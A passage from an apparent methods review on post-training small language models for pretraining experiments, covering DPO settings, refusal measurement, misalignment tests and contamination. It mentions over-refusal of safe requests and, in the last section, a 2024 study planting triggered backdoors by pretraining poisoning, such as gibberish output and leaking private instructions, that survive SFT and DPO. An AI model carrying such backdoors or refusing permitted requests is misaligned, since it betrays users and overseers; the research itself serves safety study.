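The recipe's datasets are ordinary text, so the base model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) can encode them. Chang and colleagues kept DataDecide's tokenizer without adding tokens. A new token would need a new row of randomly initialized weights, which would add another source of chance variation. Lu and colleagues used the tokenizer and chat template of the finished OLMo 2 1B assistant, which suited their checkpoints because they came from the same model's pretraining run.

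The template has to stay the same through SFT, DPO and testing, because a model trained on one set of markers may not treat another set as a conversation. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) saved the template with each SFT checkpoint and loaded it from there for DPO. Their template inserted a default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). A researcher who inherits such a template without reading it will include the default text in every test.

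Ai2's OLMo 2 template begins each conversation with a beginning-of-sequence token, which DataDecide's tokenizer lacks. OLMo's pretraining code puts an end-of-text token after every document, so this token comes immediately before each new document. Chang and colleagues used it to open every SFT and DPO example, as Ai2 had done for its first OLMo assistants.

The model learns to stop because the SFT loss includes the token that closes each answer. If the software truncates an example before that point, the model trains on an answer with no closing token.

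### Context length

A model's context length is the number of tokens it can process at once. DataDecide's models have a context length of 2,048 tokens, which is shorter than the longest SFT examples in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, so Chang and colleagues truncated examples at that length. This shortened 4.94% of the examples, compared with 1.97% in Ai2's run at 4,096 tokens. The team dropped the 1.42% of examples in which the request alone filled the context and left no part of any answer. About 3.5% of the examples therefore stayed in the training data with the end of the conversation missing.

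The limit also applies to testing. They allowed 512 tokens for each answer and removed every test prompt that left less room than that. All 64 prompts removed for this reason were long, human-written jailbreaks, so the limit made the test slightly less varied in the category they were studying.

Tice and colleagues avoided the problem by extending the context from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens during midtraining, using 25 billion tokens of long documents. Only researchers who control the last stage of base-model training can do this, and they have to do it for every arm of the experiment.

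### Learning rates, epochs and amount of data

For SFT, Chang and colleagues kept Ai2's OLMo 2 1B settings of two epochs at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, six times the rate in Tülu 3's 8B recipe. Lu and colleagues used $2\times10^{-5}$. The exact rate seems to matter little within a broad range. Mahadik and colleagues tried five learning rates on models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that no single moderate rate was best across sizes and tests, while only the highest, $5\times10^{-4}$, was consistently bad.

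The DPO stages differed far more. Chang and colleagues trained for one epoch at a learning rate of $2.5\times10^{-6}$, with Tülu 3's length-normalized loss and $\beta=5$. Lu and colleagues used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, with ordinary DPO and $\beta=0.1$. With the usual Adam-type optimizers, step size depends mainly on the learning rate, so the learning rate times the number of steps is a crude measure of how far the weights can move. In batches of 128, Chang and colleagues' 378,301 pairs make about 2,955 steps, and Lu and colleagues' 60,000 pairs make 469. The products are $7.4\times10^{-3}$ and $2.3\times10^{-4}$, a ratio of about 30. So although both studies ran "SFT then DPO" on a 1B model, Chang and colleagues applied a much stronger DPO stage.

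One reason to use less data is to save compute. In Chang and colleagues' study, the full OLMo 2 recipe took 66 hours of Nvidia H200 GPU time for each 1B model. Changing how SFT spread its work over the GPUs cut this to 30 hours, and the models behaved almost identically. One pretraining run of the same model took about 745 hours.

A smaller post-training set also suits a smaller pretraining run. For a model pretrained on 50 billion tokens, the full Dolci mixture is a much larger share of its training data than it was for Olmo 3, and may hide more of the pretraining difference. A 2026 stress test of midtraining used a tenth of Olmo 3's post-training tokens. But too little post-training data may leave the model a poor assistant, and nobody has established the right proportion.

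Researchers can also lose data by accident. Mahadik and colleagues discarded every Dolci SFT conversation with an empty or invalid turn, which cut the dataset by nearly a tenth, from 2,152,112 conversations to 1,944,341. If the discarded examples came mostly from one category, such as safety, the recipe would differ from the published one in the area where an alignment experiment is most sensitive to changes.

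Tice and colleagues added data instead. Their main test asks the model to choose between two actions, so a model that cannot answer in that format will score near 50% whatever its tendencies. They had put a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions into midtraining to teach the format, and they included the same questions in SFT, rewritten as chats. The SFT stage used about 4 billion tokens, 0.7% of what each model had already seen. The repeated questions help the test measure tendencies but make the recipe slightly different from Ai2's.

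### Preference pairs written for another model

Ai2 built the OLMo 2 1B preference mix for its own SFT model. Chang and colleagues trained all 150 of their models on the same preference pairs, so the pairs were off-policy for every model, meaning that other models had written the answers.

This matters more for a weak model because of the gap in ability. Suppose a strong model gives the tokens of its own 200-token answer a typical probability of 0.7 each, and the small model gives them 0.4. The small model is then $(0.7/0.4)^{200}$, or about $4\times10^{48}$, times less likely to write the whole answer. In practice it would never write that answer or the rejected one.

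DPO still runs normally. The loss starts at 0.693 however unlikely the answers are, and it falls as the model learns to separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones. But the model is learning to rank texts that it would not produce. Its own answers change only as far as this training generalizes, perhaps through features that a weak model can pick up easily, such as length, layout or tone.

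The loss can also fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls faster. The lost probability moves to other text, and the loss doesn't determine which text. A strong SFT model probably has plenty of sensible alternatives, but a weak one may drift into repetition or a habit that doesn't appear in the preference pairs.

Lu and colleagues' results are consistent with this account. After DPO, the arm that had finished pretraining on web text picked the better answer in 49.3% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs, no better than chance, while its refusal of harmful requests fell by 32 points. DPO therefore changed the model without teaching it to recognize the answers that UltraFeedback's raters preferred. They did not test on-policy pairs, so it is unknown how much of this comes from the origin of the pairs.

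Sharing one set of preference pairs keeps the post-training data the same for every arm. If each arm wrote its own pairs, an arm pretrained on safety text might write more refusals, and DPO would then train on them. The final gap between arms would combine the pretraining difference with a difference in post-training data, and nobody could separate the two.

Shared pairs may not suit every arm equally well. A model whose pretraining data excluded a topic will probably assign lower probability to answers about that topic than an unfiltered model does. Before DPO begins, a researcher can measure the average log-probability that each arm's SFT checkpoint gives to the shared answers. A large difference would suggest that the pairs may affect the two arms differently.

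### How the best DPO settings move with model size

Mahadik and colleagues tested whether the DPO learning rate and $\beta$ from a published recipe carry over to another model, using five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They ran SFT once on each base model with Dolci Instruct's data, then ran DPO from that checkpoint many times on Dolci Instruct's preference pairs, changing only the learning rate and $\beta$. They ran every size on the same grid of nine combinations, with learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 $\times10^{-6}$ and $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and added some extra combinations for each size. The $\beta$ values are small because they used the ordinary DPO loss.

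The researchers scored each model on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks, in which another language model judges the quality of the answers. The other seven, including GSM8K and IFEval, have fixed scoring rules. To combine the scores, they standardized each benchmark by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then averaged the results.

At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations of settings differed by 295 points of Elo, a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons, which means the better model would win about 84.5% of the time. DPO gained 176 points over the SFT checkpoint, but the worst combinations left the model below that checkpoint.

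The best learning rate depended on the model's size and on the kind of test (all values are $\times10^{-6}$):

| Qwen3 size | Best on chat benchmarks | Best on fixed-score benchmarks | Best on all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 4B | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8B | 0.4 | 4 | 1 |
| 14B | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 |

With all eleven benchmarks combined, the best learning rate rose between the 0.6B and 1.7B models, then fell by a factor of 20 by 14B. The best $\beta$ for the combined benchmarks was always 0.01, the lowest value tested. Several of the best learning rates were also at the edge of the grid, so the true optimum may lie outside it.

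To measure the cost of borrowing settings, Mahadik and colleagues used regret:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{score with the borrowed setting}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

A regret of 0 means that the borrowed setting was the best on the target model's grid, and 1 means that it was the worst. The best setting for 0.6B had zero regret at 1.7B. The best setting for 1.7B was nearly the worst at 4B, with a regret of 0.997. The 0.6B setting did much better at 8B, with a regret of 0.287, despite the larger jump in size. Regret also depended on the direction of transfer, and was 0.784 from 4B to 14B but 0.251 from 14B to 4B.

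On the chat benchmarks, the models fell into two groups. The rankings of the nine shared combinations had a rank correlation of 0.70 between the 0.6B and 1.7B models, and correlations between 0.48 and 0.82 among the three larger models. Every correlation between the two groups was negative. Rankings also did not transfer reliably between model families at similar sizes. The correlation was 0.67 between Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B, but −0.67 between Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B.

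Changing the preference data was just as disruptive. The researchers repeated the nine combinations on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoints. The best Dolci setting had a regret of 0.00 on UltraFeedback at 0.6B, 0.25 at 1.7B, 0.67 at 4B, and 1.00 at 8B and 14B. From 1.7B upwards, the best UltraFeedback setting used the highest learning rate and the highest $\beta$ in the grid. This may be partly because one pass took 469 steps over UltraFeedback and 2,031 over Dolci, so a higher learning rate may have made up for the shorter run.

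These results are evidence against copying a setting because it worked for a model of about the same size, or for the same model with different pairs. The risk looks somewhat lower for small experimental models, since regret was lowest among the smallest models tested. However, each combination had only one training seed. Regret is also relative to the spread within a grid, so a regret of 1 can mean only a small drop in performance where all nine settings do about equally well. Finally, all the models were finished products from Alibaba or Meta, and an experimental 1B model pretrained on 100 billion tokens may behave differently.

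Choosing settings by validation loss, the most convenient method, did not work. The DPO loss on pairs kept out of training had an average regret of 0.53 across the eleven benchmarks, and at 0.6B it picked the worst combination for chat. Model judges are also unreliable for the smallest models. Two judges ranked the combinations almost identically from 1.7B upwards, with correlations of at least 0.90, but at 0.6B the correlation was −0.27, probably because they could not tell such a weak model's answers apart. DataDecide's 150M and 300M models are even smaller, so they may have the same problem.

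Short runs on the target model were more useful. After 600 steps, about 30% of training, the correlation between the ranking of settings and their final ranking was 0.85 at 0.6B, 0.90 at 1.7B and 0.63 at 14B. At 4B, the setting leading at that point also had the best final score. Stopping earlier was risky, because in the UltraFeedback runs at 1.7B the correlation on the chat benchmarks dropped to 0.08 about a fifth of the way through, then recovered to 0.72 by 30%. Mahadik and colleagues recommend short runs for narrowing the list of candidates, not for picking the winner. In their simulations, search programs that learn from earlier trials beat random choice, but only when given about as much compute time as eight full runs.

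### Tuning on one arm

If borrowed settings are unreliable, a researcher will want to tune them, and the obvious place to start is the baseline arm. Suppose, with invented figures, that two DPO learning rates give these scores on a test of helpfulness:

| | Unfiltered arm | Filtered arm |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rate | 40 | 36 |
| Higher rate | 37 | 41 |

A researcher who tunes on the unfiltered arm will choose the lower rate, apply it to both arms, and conclude that filtering lowers the score by 4 points. One who tunes on the filtered arm will choose the higher rate and conclude that filtering raises the score by 4 points. With each arm at its own best rate, the scores are 40 and 41. Both researchers gave the two arms the same recipe, as the matched comparison requires, but each chose a recipe that favoured the arm used for tuning.

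How often this happens is unclear. Two arms of one experiment are far more alike than Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B, so their best settings are probably closer together. None of these studies measured regret between arms.

The simplest way to avoid favouring one arm is to keep the published settings, since their makers never saw any of the arms. Chang and colleagues did this. The drawback is that the settings may be poor for every arm. Another option is to tune on a base model outside the comparison, such as an extra pretraining run of the same design. Mahadik and colleagues used one SFT learning rate for all their sizes because tuning it separately for each would have confounded the comparison between them.

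The most informative option is to run a small grid on every arm and report the gap at each setting. Lu and colleagues did a little of this by repeating DPO at a lower learning rate. In Chang and colleagues' runs, DPO took about 13 of the 30 H200-hours. The DPO runs in a grid can all start from one SFT checkpoint, so nine of them would take about 115 H200-hours per arm, or about 15% of the compute used to pretrain it.

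Tuning each arm separately and reporting only the best results answers the different question of which base model can become the better assistant when the recipe is tuned for it. A developer may want to know that. In either case, the test used for tuning should not be the one that measures the pretraining effect. If a researcher picks the setting with the fewest harmful answers in each arm, that choice may erase the difference under study.

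### Checks before comparing the arms

The best first check is to run the whole pipeline on a public base model and compare the result with the published assistant built from it. Chang and colleagues tried this with OLMo 2 1B, and at first their model did not match Ai2's published assistant. They measured how often each model complied with each harmful prompt in their test. The correlation between these compliance rates was 0.933 for two of their own models that differed only in post-training seed, but 0.811 for their model and Ai2's.

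They found the cause by comparing weights. Ai2 had started its SFT from a different branch of the base model's repository than the one on the main download page. With the right starting weights, the correlation with Ai2's model rose to 0.949. Refusal rates were within 3 points of Ai2's on six of seven prompt sources. On the seventh, the gap was 5.2 points, less than the 5.6 points between their own two seeds. This still broke a rule they had set in advance, but they went ahead. In a follow-up test, they traced most of the gap to small differences that arose before DPO.

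The next check is whether the assistants write coherent text. A program that labels refusals will usually count gibberish as a failure to refuse, so an arm that produces a lot of it can look unsafe. Chang and colleagues used simple rules to catch answers that repeat themselves or echo the prompt, and left those answers out of the refusal rates. They sampled 20 answers per prompt, and across 3,212 jailbreak prompts there was only one case in which a model produced no coherent answer. Incoherent text barely affected their results, since counting it as refusal changed their correlations by at most 0.0006. Weaker models may produce more of it, so an experiment that uses them should report the share of incoherent answers for every arm.

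IFEval shows whether the model has learned to follow instructions, as long as the researcher runs it with the chat template from training. After DPO, Lu and colleagues' two main arms satisfied all the instructions in 17.0% and 16.8% of prompts. Neither arm has an advantage, but both are weak assistants, since Tülu 3's 8B model scored above 80% on IFEval.

Capability tests can reveal damage only if the model already scores above chance. After DPO, the same two arms scored 25.8% and 25.2% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question. Guessing gives 25%, so this score could not have fallen even if post-training had badly damaged the model. HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage, is more useful because the arms scored 52.4% and 51.6%, well above the 25% that guessing gives.

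For DPO, it helps to check how often the model prefers the better answer in a pair. Mahadik and colleagues compared this accuracy, measured on the training pairs, with the average score over all eleven benchmarks. At a fixed $\beta$, ranking the learning rates by either measure gave almost the same order at 0.6B and 1.7B, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00, but the agreement disappeared in larger models. Although each comparison covered only a few learning rates, accuracy at chance in a model near 1B suggests that the DPO stage was too weak or that its pairs were a poor fit. Lu and colleagues got an accuracy of about 50%, which is a reason to read their study as a test of how a small, imperfect update disturbs a model rather than of what a well-tuned DPO stage would do.

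Finally, the measure needs room to rise or fall. Chang and colleagues required in advance that each of their first twelve models comply with between 10% and 90% of the jailbreak prompts on average, and that two halves of its samples agree with a reliability of at least 0.7. The models complied 46% to 51% of the time, with a reliability of at least 0.935. The models also refused 70% to 78% of plain harmful requests, so the safety training had taken hold without making them refuse everything.

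## Measuring how much of a pretraining difference remains

Once every arm has gone through the recipe and passed these checks, the researcher has a rate for each arm at each stage. Whether the pretraining effect survived can depend on how the researcher compares these rates.

### The gap and the retained share

Let $R_A(s)$ be the rate of some behaviour, such as choosing a harmful option, in arm $A$ at stage $s$. The gap between arms $A$ and $B$ at that stage is

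$$G(s) = R_A(s) - R_B(s)$$

The change in the gap is $G(\text{post}) - G(\text{base})$, in percentage points. The retained share is $G(\text{post})/G(\text{base})$.

Two arms from Tice and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic. The unfiltered arm chose the misaligned action 45% of the time as a base model and 34% of the time after SFT and DPO. The other arm, here called the supplemented arm, had about 1% extra training text, made up of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. It chose the misaligned action 9% of the time both as a base model and after SFT and DPO.

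1. The gap before post-training is $45 - 9 = 36$ points.
2. The gap afterwards is $34 - 9 = 25$ points.
3. The gap has changed by $-11$ points, and the retained share is $25/36$, or 69%.

The same calculation can use log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. The base rates become $-0.20$ and $-2.31$, a gap of 2.11. The later rates become $-0.66$ and $-2.31$, a gap of 1.65. On this scale the retained share is $1.65/2.11$, or 78%.

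These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because Tice and colleagues tested the post-trained pair with a system prompt that described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, and tested the base models without it.

The two scales can disagree much more than this. Suppose two arms start with harmful-answer rates of 50% and 40% and finish at 10% and 7%. In points, the gap falls from 10 to 3, so 30% remains. In log-odds, it falls from 0.41 to 0.39, so 96% remains. In relative terms, the effect grows, from 20% fewer harmful answers in the better arm to 30% fewer. Economists face the same problem when they compare changes over time between two groups. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) notes that an assumption of equal trends may hold in logarithms and fail in raw levels, or the reverse.

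A change in a gap's sign is more robust to the choice of scale than a change in its size. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a review of how statisticians treat effects that differ between groups, calls such a difference removable if some transformation of the scale makes it disappear. No transformation can remove a reversal, in which the treatment helps one group and harms another. A claim that post-training shrank a gap therefore has to specify the scale, but a claim that it flipped the gap doesn't. Percentage points are better for a developer who wants to know how many harmful answers users will see, while log-odds are better for asking whether the arms' underlying tendencies have moved closer together. Publishing the rates lets readers do either calculation.

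The retained share is also unreliable when the base gap is small. If the base gap is 6 points and the final gap is 4, and each could be off by 2 points, the retained share could be anywhere from 25% to 150%. Then the two gaps and their uncertainties are more useful than the ratio.

### Higher start or slower loss

Researchers can't learn how two assistants came to differ by comparing only the finished versions. Suppose one arm refuses 60% of harmful requests after DPO and the other refuses 50%. They may have started DPO at 90% and 80% and lost 30 points each, or both may have started at 90% and lost 30 and 40 points. The pretraining difference changed how the arms responded to DPO only in the second case.

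Lu and colleagues separate the two cases by measuring refusal erosion. For a benchmark $b$, let $R_b$ be the share of its prompts that a model refuses. The erosion in arm $c$ is the refusal rate after SFT minus the rate after the next stage:

$$E_b(c) = R_b(\text{SFT}, c) - R_b(\text{post}, c)$$

Protection is how much less an arm loses than a control arm does:

$$P_b(c) = E_b(\text{control}) - E_b(c)$$

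Rearranging the terms shows that protection equals the change, from SFT to the end of the next stage, in the refusal gap between arm $c$ and the control.

The control arm finished pretraining on ordinary web text, and the treated arm finished on text about harmful scenarios and how to respond to them safely. After SFT, the web arm refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety arm 88.2%. DPO then lowered the web arm's rate by 32.2 points to 57.3% and the safety arm's by 24.0 points to 64.2%. The final gap is 6.9 points, but the safety arm lost 8.2 points less than the web arm, because it started 1.3 points behind. Dividing the final gap by the initial one gives a retained share of $6.9/(-1.3)$, or about $-5$, which has no useful meaning. The direction of the result also doesn't depend on the scale, because the two arms started almost level and rates that are equal or unequal on one scale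 remain so on any other.

The measured protection depends on the control. Lu and colleagues also post-trained the starting checkpoint without any extra pretraining, and it lost 37.8 points. Compared with that control, the safety arm's protection would be 13.8 points. About 5.6 of those points come from continued pretraining of any kind, so the web arm is the right control for claims about the effect of the text's content.

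The measured protection also depends on how the benchmarks are averaged. The 8.2 points are a plain mean of the protection on three benchmarks: 3.3 on AdvBench (harmful instructions), 5.2 on BeaverTails (harmful questions) and 16.2 on the harmful half of XSTest. XSTest has only 200 harmful prompts but accounts for two-thirds of the total. Weighting every prompt equally would give about 6 points.

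### Floors, ceilings and the need to measure every stage

When an arm's rate is close to 0% or 100%, a real difference between arms may not show up. Lu and colleagues had this problem when they repeated their experiment on a checkpoint that had already trained on about 4 trillion tokens. After DPO, the web arm refused 99.7% of AdvBench prompts and the safety arm 99.9%, so AdvBench could not have shown any protection. The other two benchmarks had room for a difference, but the safety arm refused slightly less often than the web arm on both BeaverTails (69.9% vs. 70.9%) and XSTest (80.7% vs. 84.7%). A ceiling effect therefore doesn't fully explain the absence of protection at this checkpoint.

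In one arm of their experiment, Tice and colleagues added the synthetic documents at the very end of pretraining, and that base model chose the misaligned action only 0.9% of the time. After post-training, with a system prompt that identified the model as an AI assistant, the rate was 14.4%. A rate of 0.9% has almost no room to fall, so this floor effect made some narrowing of the gap between arms likely whatever the recipe contained.

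Log-odds do not solve this problem. As *A new measure of treatment effect for random-effects meta-analysis* (2018) explains, they are undefined at 0% and 100%, and analysts usually add half a case to each count to get around that. The size of the gap between arms then depends on the length of the test. For an arm with no harmful answers, the adjusted log-odds are $\ln(0.5/200.5) = -5.99$ on 200 questions and $-8.29$ on 2,000. A harder test, on which the arms score somewhere in the middle, is a better remedy.

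Measuring after every stage helps show where a gap opens or closes. After SFT, Lu and colleagues' two arms were within about a point of each other on refusal, capability and instruction following. A researcher who stopped there would have reported no effect, and testing only the finished assistants would not have shown which stage produced the difference. Lu and colleagues also measured refusal at many points during DPO and found that the safety arm overtook the web arm partway through.

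A test over three seeds can easily miss a real difference, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that two arms match after SFT. Lu and colleagues compared refusal in the web and safety arms over three post-training seeds and got $p = 0.069$, which they treat as no significant difference. The web arm was ahead, so any real difference would count against their conclusion.

A refusal rate means little for a base model, which has had no SFT to teach it to refuse. Most experiments therefore need one test that works at every stage of training and another for the finished assistant.

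### Two-option questions

Two-choice questions suit base models because the model only has to continue the text with a letter. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 such questions with Claude Opus 4.5, giving it blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action.

A researcher can score the answer by counting which letter the model prefers or by averaging the probability it gives to the misaligned letter. If a model gives the misaligned letter a probability of 0.6 on every question, counting choices gives a misalignment rate of 100%, and averaging probabilities gives 60%. If post-training lowers the probability to 0.4, the first score drops to 0% and the second to 40%. Changing the scoring method between stages can therefore make a gap between models grow or vanish.

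Small models often favour one position, such as the first option, regardless of content. Tice and colleagues asked each question in four wordings and both orders, then averaged the eight results. This stops position from favouring either answer, but it also pulls a biased model's score towards 50%. If two arms would both choose the misaligned action 30% of the time, but one answers by position on 40% of the questions, that arm will score $0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 30 = 38\%$, creating a false gap of 8 points. This could have affected their results because the unfiltered arm had the largest position bias of their models, although they chose wordings that kept the bias small.

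Not understanding the questions has the same effect. On TRAIT, a personality test, the filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model probably didn't know much about how an AI system should behave, which moved its answers closer to random. On a test where most models score below 50%, an arm that doesn't understand the questions looks more misaligned. Adding some two-option questions with an obvious, harmless right answer would help to identify such an arm.

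Even with a well-behaved model, the test measures which of two prepared actions the model prefers, so it cannot show whether the model would have produced either one on its own.

### Recognizing refusals in written answers

After SFT, a researcher can have the model answer prompts and count how often it refuses, but the count depends on the generation settings. Lu and colleagues always took the most likely next token and stopped after 64 tokens. This gives one answer per prompt, so a model that would refuse a prompt 55% of the time may be counted as always refusing it. A short limit can also cut off what follows an opening apology. Chang and colleagues sampled 20 longer answers per prompt, which measures each prompt's refusal rate in steps of 5 percentage points but takes far more computation.

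The cheapest way to label the answers is to search them for phrases such as "I cannot". The alternative is a classifier such as WildGuard, a language model trained to judge whether an answer is a refusal. Checks against human labels have found errors in both directions:

- *Missed refusals.* *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 answers from 32 models. The list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined in indirect language.
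- *Too many refusals.* In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a pattern search agreed with human labels on 80% of 200 answers and counted more refusals than people did. Its patterns included ethics disclaimers and misuse warnings, which a model can add to a helpful answer.
- *False matches in the middle of an answer.* *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) checked 67 answers that a search had flagged. All 54 with the phrase at the very start were refusals, and the four false alarms had it inside a long, substantive answer.

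Suppose the search catches a share $h$ of real refusals and wrongly flags a share $f$ of other answers. If the true refusal rate is $r$, the measured rate is $hr + f(1-r)$. When $h$ and $f$ are the same for both arms, the measured gap is $(h-f)$ times the true gap. The 31-phrase list had $h = 0.56$ and $f = 0.04$, so it would reduce a true gap of 20 points to about 10.

If $h$ and $f$ also stay constant from stage to stage, they cancel out of the retained share. But SFT teaches stock phrases for refusing, which may raise $h$. If $h$ rises from 0.56 to 0.95 while the true gap stays at 20 points, the measured gap grows from 10.5 to about 18, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that post-training enlarged the effect. DPO could cause the opposite error by teaching the model to refuse in less standard words, which would make it seem to refuse less often.

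Lu and colleagues tested their keyword search, which looked for ten phrases in the first 300 characters of an answer, against this possibility. They generated new answers from both arms after SFT and after DPO, this time with up to 256 tokens, and labelled the same text with the search and with WildGuard. The two agreed on 97–99% of answers. Average protection over five benchmarks was 9.3 points by keyword and 8.2 by WildGuard, with the same sign on every benchmark. On AdvBench, protection was 3.1 points by keyword and 1.4 by WildGuard, so that result is much less certain than the average.

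A classifier's labels also need checking. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), WildGuard's labels matched human judgement on 96.3% of answers to XSTest, compared with 90.0% for a phrase search. WildGuard was far less accurate on the jailbreak prompts that Chang and colleagues gave to their 1B models. Its labels implied that the models failed to refuse 52.8% of the time, but the figure fell to 27.8% after the researchers labelled answers themselves and corrected for the errors they found. Only about half of the answers that WildGuard counted as compliance really were. Chang and colleagues labelled answers without knowing which model had written them or how WildGuard had labelled them, and settled their own disagreements before the comparison. A pretraining experiment can use the same procedure on answers from every arm and stage to check whether the classifier's errors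 are the same size throughout.

Refusal is also only a proxy for safety. When Lu and colleagues used WildGuard to judge whether the answers were harmful, they found at most a weak difference between the web and safety arms. The safety arm also refused more on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains safe or borderline requests that models often refuse by mistake. Measured by keyword, its protection was 13.5 points on those requests and 11.3 on OR-Bench's toxic requests. The safety text had preserved a general tendency to refuse, including where refusing was wrong. If a researcher tests only harmful requests, an arm that refuses more of everything will look safer.

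### When the prompt changes between stages

Base models and assistants usually need different prompts, so the effect of changing the prompt can be mistaken for an effect of post-training. Tice and colleagues began every base prompt by telling the model it was an artificial intelligence, and ended it with an answer label and an open bracket so that the next token would be a letter. Their chat prompts had neither this opening nor this ending. They tested each assistant with no system prompt and with three different ones. The table shows the gap between the unfiltered arm and two others, and what share of it remained after post-training, calculated from the rates they report.

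| Prompt | Gap to filtered arm | Retained | Gap to supplemented arm | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.8 | – | 35.5 | – |
| Assistant, no system prompt | 4.1 | 30% | 21.7 | 61% |
| "AI assistant" | 9.6 | 70% | 28.6 | 81% |
| "Helpful AI assistant" | 7.8 | 57% | 26.2 | 74% |
| "Helpful, honest, and harmless" | 5.8 | 42% | 24.2 | 68% |

Post-training appears to have removed either 70% or 30% of the effect of filtering, depending on the system prompt. These shares are rough because the gaps are only a few points wide and each rate has a standard error of one to two points. The system prompt plausibly matters because filtering removed text about AI systems, so the arms should differ most when the prompt identifies the model as an AI system. The base prompts did this, unlike the assistants' plain prompts. The loss measured without a system prompt therefore combines the effect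 of post-training with the effect of omitting that identification. The "AI assistant" row is probably the fairest comparison because it most closely matches the base prompts.

The gap to the supplemented arm is smaller in percentage points with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt than with the "AI assistant" prompt, partly because the longer prompt lowered the rates of both arms. In log-odds, the gap is 1.59 with both prompts.

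Lu and colleagues measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in three ways: by the probability of each answer in plain text, by the same probability inside the chat template, and by having the model write an answer in chat. The six arms ranked differently under each method, so the researchers dropped sycophancy as evidence.

The best way to avoid mistaking a format effect for a post-training effect is to compare the base model and the finished assistant in the same format. A researcher can give the assistant the same plain-text question as the base model, and give the base model the question as a dialogue. If the gap changes when only the format changes, the researcher can subtract that change before attributing the rest to post-training. An assistant may behave oddly outside its chat template, so this works better as a check than as the main result.

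### Overlap between training text and test questions

A model may do well on test questions that are also in its training data without having learned anything more general. In a pretraining experiment, the most dangerous source of this overlap is the intervention data, because only one arm trains on it. Lu and colleagues built their safety text partly from BeaverTails, which they also used as a test. Of its 1,000 test prompts, 196 overlapped with the safety text, 185 of them word for word. AdvBench had 2 overlapping prompts out of 520, and XSTest had 3 out of 200. Removing all the overlapping prompts lowered the safety arm's average protection from 9.1 points to 8.2.

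The recipe's own data can also contaminate the test, though less obviously because every arm trains on it. It can teach all the arms the same answers and so hide a real gap. Chang and colleagues used Tülu 3's eight-token overlap rule to compare their test prompts with every user message in the SFT and DPO data. Lambert and colleagues had used the rule to delete training examples, but Chang and colleagues deleted test prompts instead, which left the published recipe intact. They also searched for exact matches to prompts shorter than eight tokens. If any prompt built on a jailbreak template failed either check, they removed every prompt built on that template, which eliminated 18 of 114 templates. These checks reduced the set from 6,532 prompts to 6,290.

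Checking a dataset's labels can't replace searching its contents. Chang and colleagues used preference data in which no source is marked as safety data, but 14,534 of the pairs reuse a safety prompt from the SFT data word for word.

The eight-token rule also wrongly removes some short prompts. If a 12-token request shares a stock eight-token opening with a harmless training example, two-thirds of it matches. That exceeds the limit of one half, so the rule removes the request even if the subjects are unrelated. Chang and colleagues noticed such cases but kept the rule because they had set it before seeing any results.

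Searching for shared words misses text that covers the same situation in different words. Tice and colleagues generated nearly 3,000 synthetic documents from each of 2,671 test questions, so they held out another 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks. Documents about well-behaved AI lowered the base model's misalignment on the held-out questions from 40% to 6%, almost as large a drop as on the questions with matching documents. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the questions with matching documents but left it at 40% on the held-out ones, so this effect may not extend beyond the situations in the documents. The two sets of questions are still closely similar, because the same model wrote both in the same format from writing on the same subject.

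## Pretraining effects that survive supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Much of the evidence on survival comes from experiments that add a small amount of unusual text to the pretraining data and then look for its effect in the post-trained assistant. In an early experiment in 2024, security researchers tested whether an outsider who plants text on the web could change a chatbot that its developer later post-trains on clean data.

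### An early test with poisoned data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used OLMo's code to pretrain models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, the text collection behind the first OLMo models. In the altered, or "poisoned", versions, 0.1% of the tokens belonged to documents written to plant one unwanted behaviour. They then trained every model with SFT and DPO on two public datasets, OpenAssistant for helpfulness and HH-RLHF for safety.

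The researchers tried four behaviours. In three, the model was supposed to misbehave only when a fixed trigger string appeared in the conversation.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | yes | survived |
| Repeating its private instructions | yes | survived |
| Complying with harmful requests | yes | did not survive |
| Favouring one product, or one false fact, over another | no | survived |

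The gibberish behaviour was the most durable. With the trigger present, up to 100% of the post-trained models' answers were gibberish. An answer counted as gibberish if Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave its average token a probability below about 1%. Without the trigger, the altered models were as coherent as the clean ones. The behaviour also lasted when the dose was cut a hundredfold, to 0.001% of the tokens.

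Zhang and colleagues counted a behaviour as persistent if it still differed measurably from the clean model's after post-training. They gave only qualitative examples for the base models, because most of these behaviours are hard to measure outside a conversation. Their results therefore show that some effects survived, but can't be used to calculate what share of each effect remained.

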